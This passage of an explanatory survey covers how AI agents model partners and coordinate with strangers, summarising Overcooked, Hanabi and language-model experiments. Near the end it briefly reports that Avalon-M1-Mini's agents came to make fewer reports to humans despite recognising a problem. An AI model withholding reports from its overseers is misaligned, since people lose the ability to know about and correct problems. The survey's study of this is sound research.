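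Part of this gap may arise simply because the agent that couldn't control its partner's job had less evidence to remember. Its partner switched jobs only halfway through the game, so until then the agent had seen only one of the two speeds. An agent that controls its partner's job can try the partner at both jobs whenever it likes.

Another surprising result is that the probes did better with the agent that had trained with only one partner than with the agent that couldn't choose. Nothing in the one-partner agent's training rewarded remembering how partners differ. A network with memory evidently retains some information about whatever it sees, so a successful probe alone is weak evidence that training produced a partner model. The differences between agents, together with the better job choices, are stronger evidence.

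In another experiment, the researchers swapped the partner halfway through a 600-step game for one with the opposite strengths. Soup production recovered, and the agent moved the new partner to the other job. But half of the training games had included a switch, so the agent had practiced noticing one.

Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained blind agents, which could see only their own square, with partners that differed in how often they prepared ingredients and moved at random. These agents averaged 9.43 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for blind agents trained with only one partner and 1.08 for blind agents without memory. The researchers describe this as partner modeling, but soup counts don't show whether the agents modeled their partners or only reacted to events in the game. An agent that fetches onions whenever the pot stays empty too long would adapt to a bad partner without representing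 anything about that partner.

When the researchers made the learning agent faster, it learned to ignore its partner's abilities, presumably because it could do most of the work itself. When they made it slower, it had trouble learning to cook at all. They therefore chose a speed in between, at which a model of its partner was useful.

### Agents built to infer a partner's task

Designers can also build a partner model into an agent. The simulated cooks in *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) use *Bayesian Delegation* to infer from a partner's movements which part of the recipe it is working on. The cooks don't train together. Each one assumes that its partner usually takes efficient steps toward its goal, and works backwards from those steps to the goal.

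The probability of an action, if the partner is doing a certain job, is proportional to

e^(−β × cost)

where the cost is what the partner would still have to spend on the job if it started with that action. Each time step costs 1, and moving costs another 0.1. The number β, which is 1.3, determines how strongly the agent expects efficient behavior.

Suppose a partner stands in a corridor, with lettuce four squares to its right and a tomato four squares to its left. Walking straight to the lettuce costs 4 × 1.1 = 4.4. Waiting one step first costs 5.4, and stepping left first costs 6.6, because the partner then needs six moves. These costs give the following probabilities:

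| Partner's next action | If it is fetching the lettuce | If it is fetching the tomato |
|---|---|---|
| Step right | 75% | 4% |
| Stand still | 20% | 20% |
| Step left | 4% | 75% |

If the agent thought both jobs equally likely at first and the partner steps right, then by Bayes' rule the probability that the partner is fetching the lettuce is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.04), or about 95%. A second step right raises it to 99.7%. If the partner instead steps back left, the probability returns to 50%, and if the partner stands still, it stays at 95%. So the agent can go for the tomato after a single step, while an agent that reacts only to moved objects would have to wait until the partner picks up the lettuce.

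The full method does this for every way of assigning jobs to cooks, including those in which several cooks share a job. It starts by giving more weight to jobs that the cooks can finish sooner. Each cook then picks the most likely assignment and does its part.

Wang and colleagues compared these cooks with simpler ones in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe. These are the average numbers of steps the teams needed:

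| Team | Full method | Keeps its first beliefs | Updates, but starts with equal beliefs | Ignores the others' jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooks | 35.3 | 37.6 | 50.4 | 71.1 |
| Three cooks | 34.5 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 75.9 |

Cooks took more steps when they ignored their teammates' jobs, but the gain from considering those jobs came mainly from starting with sensible beliefs, not from watching teammates. For two cooks, sensible starting beliefs saved about 15 steps, while updating beliefs during the game saved only about 2, which is close to the uncertainty in the averages. Updating saved about 7 steps for three cooks, perhaps because more teammates can clash in more ways.

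Cooks that kept their first beliefs could get stuck, for instance when one held a plate, the other held lettuce, and neither put anything down. Cooks that updated their beliefs could get out of this by giving way.

Wang and colleagues also asked 45 people to judge what the cooks in six scenes were doing. The full method matched the participants' judgments better than the four alternatives did, although the researchers had chosen β to fit the data from this experiment.

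Bayesian Delegation's partner model isn't emergent, because its designers supplied the list of possible jobs. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) takes a similar approach with a neural network. It trains the network to recognize intentions from a fixed list, such as picking up an onion, and the game provides the correct labels.

*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) focuses on estimating what a partner can do. In its version of Overcooked, one partner can't handle vegetables and another can't cut food or deliver dishes. But even knowing all of a partner's abilities may not be enough to predict which plan it will follow, because several plans for the same dish can be about equally good.

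### Does specialization make partner models less useful?

A fixed division of labor makes teammates predictable, so they have less to learn by modeling one another. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If a teammate is equally likely to go to any of three landmarks, its choice carries about 1.58 bits. In the run described above, agent 1's choices carried about 0.89 bits and agent 3's only about 0.08, so agent 3's teammates had almost nothing to gain from watching where it was going.

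A fixed division can also make each member harder to replace. If agent 3 fails, the team fails too unless a teammate notices the gap and covers landmark 3. A teammate can notice the gap without a partner model if the undone work is visible, as when an ant responds to hungry larvae. But a partner model helps when the agent has to act before the gap appears, or judge whether a missing teammate is late or not coming.

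Both arguments can be right, because they apply at different times. Suppose checking on a teammate lowers the reward by 0.05 points per round but saves 1 point whenever the teammate fails. If the teammate fails in 1% of training rounds, checking saves only 0.01 points per round on average, so training discourages it. If the teammate later fails in 20% of rounds, checking would save 0.2 points per round, four times the 0.05 points it loses, but the agent never learned to do it. Training with reliable specialists therefore does little to encourage partner models, even though the team may need them badly once a specialist becomes unreliable.

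The experiments fit this reasoning. Agents kept favorite landmarks when their teammates had regular places, and adapted when the designers shuffled those places. The cook with a single partner adapted less well than the cook that had met many. In the cooking experiment, specialization and partner models also supported each other, since the cook needed to know its partner's strengths to give it the right job. They support each other in couples with a transactive memory too.

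Acting on a partner model can also do harm. If a hider wrongly concludes that its teammate has given up, it may abandon its own box and leave a hole in the shelter. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, calculate how accurate a partner model has to be before an agent should act on it. The threshold is L / (1 + L), where L is the loss from a wrong belief divided by the gain from a correct one. It is 50% when the loss equals the gain, and 75% when the loss is three times the gain.

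Having several teammates watch for the same gap adds little protection when they are copies of one language model, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. Beaumaster and Schrater found that the error rate on teammates the models had evidence about fell from 32% with GPT-5.4-mini to 11% with Claude Opus 5.5, but the chance that all three copies misread the same teammate fell only from 16% to 9%. If the stronger model's mistakes were independent across copies, all three would be wrong only about 0.1% of the time. Instead, when one copy misreads a teammate, the other two misread it as well about four times in five.

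## What happens when a teammate is replaced

A specialist that ignores its teammates can be a perfect teammate as long as the team stays together. In the game with two jobs, each self-play run settles into either agent 1 doing job A and agent 2 doing job B, or the reverse. The two conventions are equally good, and the trained pair scores 1 every time.

Suppose we train two pairs separately, then put agent 1 from the first run with agent 2 from the second. If chance decided which convention each run settled on, the two agents' conventions match half the time. Mixed pairs therefore score 0.5 on average, no better than two agents that toss coins. Each mixed pair scores either 1 every time or 0 every time, so testing only a few pairs can give an average far from 0.5.

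This weakness doesn't show up in self-play because the partner never does anything unexpected. An agent that always does job A therefore scores as well in training as one that watches its partner and takes whichever job is left.

A newcomer is less likely to fit into a larger team. Suppose n agents do n different jobs, one leaves, and a replacement arrives from another training run. If the newcomer always does the same job, and that job is equally likely to be any of the n, it has a 1/n chance of doing the open job. Otherwise it repeats a teammate's job and the open job goes undone.

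| Team size | Chance that the newcomer fills the gap | Average share of jobs done |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 20% | 84% |
| 10 | 10% | 91% |

If the team needs every job done, its average score equals the value in the middle column and gets worse as the team grows. If each job counts separately, one bad replacement matters less in a bigger team.

When the newcomer takes a job that a teammate is already doing, the team can recover if that teammate notices and moves to the open job. The newcomer could move instead, but if both move, they are back to the tie between identical agents. A move by any other teammate doesn't help, because it leaves that teammate's own job undone.

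### Why agents fail with strangers

Researchers measure this problem with cross-play between separately trained agents. A low score can have at least three causes:

- **Convention.** Both agents can do the task, but they expect to split it differently.
- **Skill.** One agent can't do its part with any partner.
- **Unfamiliar situations.** The stranger's behavior, or a new environment, leads to a state that the agent never met in training, and it doesn't know what to do there.

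Researchers can first check for a lack of skill by scoring each agent with its own training partner. An agent that does well with that partner but badly with new ones is skilled but dependent on its partner. A clash of conventions is harder to tell apart from an unfamiliar situation, because a partner with a different convention also creates unfamiliar situations. To separate the two, researchers can pair the agent with a partner that has no convention, such as one that moves at random, or keep the training partner and change the room.

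### Early results in Hanabi and Overcooked

The best-known demonstrations come from 2019 and 2020. The agents are old now, but later researchers still use the same two games.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other hints about color or number and try to play the cards of each color in order. The maximum score is 25, and three wrong plays end the game. A convention in Hanabi is an agreement about what a hint means rather than who does which job, but it poses the same problem, since many conventions would work equally well.

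Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using different network designs and random starting points. Zero-shot coordination means working with a partner one has never met, with no time to practice. These are the average scores:

| Training method | With its own training partner | With agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
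| Standard self-play (SAD) | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods score almost equally well in self-play, so the standard agents did not lack skill, but cross-play scores range from 2.52 to 22.07. In one pair, an agent used a color hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner understood it as "play your second card". Two agents with clashing hint conventions do worse than agents that ignore hints, because each acts confidently on wrong information.

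The averages are also sensitive to individual agents. Leaving out the worst of the 12 agents raised the third method's score from 17.65 to 21.09, so most of those agents cooperated fairly well and one did not.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, recorded about 16 games between people in each of five Overcooked kitchens and split the recordings in half. They trained a network to imitate the players in one half and used it as a training partner for a learning agent. They trained a second network to imitate the players in the other half and used it as the test partner.

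Agents trained by self-play did very well with their own copies and much worse with the imitated human. The agent that had trained with the first imitation did better, though usually not as well as an agent that had trained with the test partner. Some drop in score was unavoidable because an imitated human is a weaker cook than a trained agent, but the self-play agents scored well below the one trained with the test partner.

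Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with an imitation of a human player did better than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. The differences were smaller than in simulation, perhaps because real people adapt. In one kitchen, the self-play agents kept to a particular route to deliver soup, and people learned to stay out of the way.

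Several of the failures that Carroll and colleagues describe come from a fixed division of labor. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one. When a person filled the bottom pot, the agent waited for somebody to serve the soup from the top. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents acted as if everyone would go round in one direction, and they kept bumping into people who went the other way until those people gave up.

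Carroll and colleagues also considered whether models that imitate humans are more erratic and so prepare an agent for more situations. They thought this explanation unlikely, partly because a planning program that can handle any state also did worse when it expected an ideal partner. But they acknowledged that training on a wide enough range of states might recover most of the lost performance, and suggested training one agent on many kitchens.

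OpenAI Five also played on teams with people. These mixed teams did well, but Carroll and colleagues note that this may reflect the agents' individual ability rather than coordination.

### Forbidding arbitrary conventions

Hu, Lerer and colleagues developed *other-play*, a method that prevents agents from relying on some arbitrary conventions during training. They explain it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they both get its reward. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9.

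Agents that train together settle on one of the nine 1-point levers, and agents from another run can't know which. If two agents from different runs each pick a 1-point lever, they match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average, whereas they would earn 0.9 by both picking the 0.9 lever. Agents trained in self-play would never settle on that lever, because a pair that trains together can always earn 1 by matching on another.

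Other-play gets agents to choose the 0.9 lever by shuffling labels. It works like this:

1. The designers list the game's *symmetries*, which are ways of relabeling the game without changing its rules. In the lever game, any reordering of the nine 1-point levers is a symmetry. In Hanabi, any swap of colors is one.
2. In every training game, each agent sees the game through its own random relabeling, so a code that depends on "red" meaning something special stops working.
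3. The agents learn the policy that scores best on average across these relabelings.

Training maximizes the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabelings φ, where J is the team's expected score and π₁ and π₂ are the two agents' policies.

Other-play can't help in a single round of the game with two jobs. It swaps the labels A and B for the partner half the time, so the pair averages 0.5 whatever it does. Over many rounds, the agents can still divide the work by keeping their jobs after the first success, which works under any labels.

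Agents from separate training runs can still fail to coordinate, because the runs could settle on different habits. A pair that swaps jobs after every successful round does just as well as a pair that keeps them, and relabeling the jobs doesn't turn one habit into the other. If an agent that keeps its job meets one that swaps, both choose the same job after a success, so the next round fails. Assuming that both choose at random after a failure, they succeed in only a third of the rounds, compared with half if they chose at random every time.

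Something similar happened in Hanabi. The worst partner among the other-play agents used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling colors doesn't disturb this code, which treats all colors alike. Agents with small networks coordinated almost perfectly with partners they hadn't trained with, but agents with larger networks developed more varied strategies and scored lower in cross-play.

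To test other-play with people, Hu, Lerer and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, play with two agents. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and lost all three lives in 45% of games. With a strong self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85% of games. The two agents played each of 20 decks with different people, and the other-play agent did better on 15 decks and tied on two. The test was small, and the other-play agent was also trained on an extra prediction task, but the difference was large.

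In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that other-play agents averaged 23.98 when playing with copies of themselves and 17.36 when the three agents came from different runs. The paper's own method, at its first level, trains agents to play without conventions. These agents scored almost the same with copies of themselves (20.52) as with agents from different runs (20.41), but their teams of copies scored about 3.5 points less than the other-play teams of copies, which used conventions.

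Neither method did well with Clone Bot, which the researchers use as an indication of how agents would do with people. Other-play averaged 12.18 and off-belief learning 13.10. An agent without conventions of its own still has to deal with its partner's conventions.

Researchers usually test cross-play by pairing agents trained with the same program from different random numbers. Two companies that agreed to use other-play would each write their own program, and their agents might work together less well. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this in Yokai, a cooperative game proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. They trained 176 teams using 22 versions of other-play that differed in details such as memory type and learning schedule.

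They first removed 11 versions whose teams averaged below 5 points in self-play, so that a lack of skill wouldn't distort the results. Among the other 11, agents averaged 4.89 with strangers from the same version and 4.85 with strangers from other versions, a difference well within the margin of error. The versions were all variations on one learning algorithm and came from one group, so independent programs might differ more.

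### Training with many partners

Other-play requires designers to know a game's symmetries in advance. An alternative is to let an agent practice with many partners, but this only works if the partners differ. Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained a population of agents together in Hanabi, but the resulting agents could not play with unfamiliar partners. Agents that learn together tend to adopt the same conventions, so a population can behave much like one self-play pair.

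Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, avoided this with *fictitious co-play*. They trained 32 partners separately, so that each could settle on its own convention. They saved a copy of each partner at the start, middle and end of training to get partners of different skill. Then they trained a new agent with these saved partners, which they kept fixed so that the agent had to adapt to them.

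To find out which kind of variety mattered, they also trained an agent with only the 32 finished partners. These are the average numbers of soups delivered per game:

| Test partner | Trained with partners at three skill levels | Trained with finished partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a human player | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Other self-play agents, varying in skill and design | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

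The agent in the right-hand column had met 32 experts, and probably several conventions, but never a partner that stood around or got in the way. The clearest case is the bottom row, where the partner was untrained. That partner had no convention to clash with and contributed little or nothing, so the agent needed to do most of the work itself, but it delivered only one soup. So in Overcooked, much of what looks like a problem of conventions may come from the agent never having met a weak partner.

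Strouse and colleagues also recruited 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with a series of agents. Teams that included the fictitious co-play agent delivered the most soups on average, and people preferred it to every other type of agent. Like the people, it used both pots about equally, while the other agents relied heavily on one.

Designers can also look for conventions deliberately instead of relying on different starting points. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes an agent trained with a set of differing conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only agent in the study that scored higher with people than an expert human partner did, although the result was barely statistically significant. People's behavior best matched the plain self-play convention in about half of the moments where the choice of convention mattered, so an agent that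 knew only that convention would often have misread its partner.

### Training in many kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues tried the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had suggested. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), they trained agents only with copies of themselves, but in a different environment each time.

Jha and colleagues started with a small, two-job version of the problem. Two agents begin on opposite sides of a grid. They earn 3 points for each step they spend on different green squares and lose 1 point every step. If the squares never move, one pair may learn that red goes up and blue goes down, and another pair the opposite. The researchers instead moved the squares and the starting positions at random in every training game.

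An agent that responded perfectly to any partner would need 3 steps to reach its square, so over 100 steps it would earn 191 of a possible 200 points, or 0.955. Agents that had trained with moving squares scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners in a layout they had never seen. When agents could see only nearby squares, all scores fell, but the cross-environment agents still scored highest at 0.74, compared with 0.61 for agents trained by fictitious co-play and 0.03 for plain self-play agents.

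In another variation, a second pair of target squares gave teams four conventions to choose from. The cross-environment agents then scored only 0.404 with strangers, compared with 0.251 for fictitious co-play and 0.083 for self-play. Changing the environment rules out some arbitrary conventions, such as "go up", which stops working when the squares move. But agents can still adopt "take the square further to the left", because it works in every layout.

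For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ different kitchens. They compared their agents with fictitious co-play and with E3T, a self-play method that adds random moves to the partner's behavior and trains a network to predict them. These two methods trained separate agents for each of the five standard kitchens, and those agents scored zero in 100 new kitchens. They had learned to cook only in the kitchen they trained in. Clashing conventions alone can't explain the zero scores, since agents with clashing conventions would still deliver some soup by luck.

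Eighty people then played with these agents in the two hardest standard kitchens. The cross-environment agents had never trained in either kitchen, but they scored higher than the fictitious co-play agents, which had trained in both. E3T, which had also trained in both, scored highest, but people rated the cross-environment agents the most adaptable and least frustrating, and bumped into them least. Jha and colleagues suggest that adapting to a person can lower the score when the person has a poor strategy.

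Jha and colleagues also tried combining both kinds of variety by adding E3T's erratic partners to the changing kitchens. The score with unfamiliar partners in the standard kitchens fell from 130.51 to 28.21. They think the combination was too hard to learn with the network size and amount of training they used.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) successfully combined varied partners with varied environments in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They first trained partners in many kitchens and saved them at three stages of skill, as in fictitious co-play. Then they trained a new agent with those fixed partners, again in many kitchens, and had it predict the next state of the game. Predicting well requires some idea of what the partner will do, so this task encourages the agent to model its partner. Removing the prediction task lowered the cross-play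 score.

Another experiment tested whether varying the environment is enough by itself to prepare agents for new partners, using a simple game in which both agents have to go to the same one of two goals. Agents trained with fixed goals failed when the goals moved. Agents trained through self-play with varied goals coped with new goals but did worse with new partners. When both the goals and the partner were new, they earned about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners. So self-play can still produce private conventions when the environment varies.

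The study had 73 people each play with six types of agent in one of two kitchens. The new agent had the highest average score, and people rated it the most adaptable, although it had never trained in those kitchens. The comparison left out E3T, which scored best in the study by Jha and colleagues, so it isn't clear that the new method is the best overall.

Another recent method, from *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), exposes agents to a range of imperfect partners. It reduced collisions with human partners in the game Overcooked. Human-agent teams still generally scored lower than teams of two agents, which the researchers attribute to differences in how well people knew the game.

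People also do some of the adapting. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people who cooked with an AI agent tended to deliver dishes rather than put onions in the pot, although this made no clear difference to the team's score. So a division of labor can form with an unfamiliar teammate, but the person may be the one who adapts. Pairs of people improved over successive games as they worked out a shared strategy.

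### Language models as strangers

Language models have all learned from human text, so they might share conventions even if they have never worked together. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) offers early evidence for this in Hanabi. The model Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points in teams of its own copies, and o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and one to four copies of o4-mini scored in between, rather than collapsing as the trained agents did. But both models score far below the 24 points of trained agents, so they may have fewer private codes that a new teammate wouldn't know.

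*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) found serious failures in simpler games. In one, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. The team earns 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal to Bob by switching a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall that hides the animal from him. She can also end the game and earn 1 point.

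Alice and Bob can earn 10 points if they have agreed what the light means. If they haven't, Bob reads it correctly half the time, and the team averages 0. Two strangers should therefore remove the wall, which earns 10 − 5 = 5 points. The researchers explained cross-play to the models and told them to aim for a high cross-play score.

Many models signaled anyway. Gemini 3 Pro used the light for "cat", and GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog". In one failed game, Gemini noted in its reasoning that the choice was arbitrary, then settled on one meaning as the usual one, while GPT-5.2 called the opposite meaning natural. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, mostly chose the safe option. Newer models were not consistently better, and GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

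A language model can fail to coordinate even with a copy of itself. When Hayler and colleagues told the models that their partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. It apparently acted as if its copy would settle on the same natural meaning, but the copies did not agree reliably, and the scores fell.

The models coordinated better when they were all given the same short text of general principles for coordinating. In the cat-and-dog game, they then consistently removed the wall and earned 5 points. The text is similar to other-play in that the agents agree beforehand on how to choose a strategy rather than on the strategy itself.

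### Unable or unwilling

Agents that train only with their own copies often do badly with people, which might seem to suggest that they will treat humans as outsiders. That could mean they are unable to coordinate with people because they don't know how a person will split the work, or unwilling to cooperate because they put their own group's interests first.

There is good evidence that agents trained with copies of themselves often can't coordinate with people. They can also fail to coordinate with other AI agents. Standard Hanabi agents averaged only 2.52 points when paired with others trained by the same method. People have a similar difficulty, as the radio builders did when researchers reshuffled their groups. But training with copies doesn't always cause this problem. Jha and colleagues' cross-environment agents trained only with copies of themselves, and people found them the easiest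 to work with.

These experiments can't show whether agents are unwilling to cooperate, because they give both partners the same reward. When an Overcooked agent blocks a person in the corridor, it delays its own soup too. The agent may look stubborn because it trained with copies of itself that always went round the same way, so it never had to learn to give way. The language models in the cat-and-dog game are an even clearer case, since they were told to do well with strangers and still failed.

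To test willingness, researchers would need a game in which an agent can gain at its partner's expense. They could pair the agent with a copy of itself in some rounds and, in others, with a stranger programmed to behave exactly as the copy does. If the agent took more from the stranger, unfamiliar behavior could not be the reason. Avalon-M1-Mini's agents came to make fewer reports to humans. That decline is closer to a question of willingness because most of the agents still recognized the problem, but the cause of the decline is unknown.

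An agent can also coordinate well and still not do what its partner wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup, which takes more steps in that kitchen. A fictitious co-play agent spoiled the person's plan because all of its many practice partners had learned to make onion soup, which earned the most reward. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that fictitious co-play doesn't guarantee that an agent will respect its partner's preferences. Practicing with more partners of the same kind wouldn't solve this, since they would all be trying to maximize the same score.
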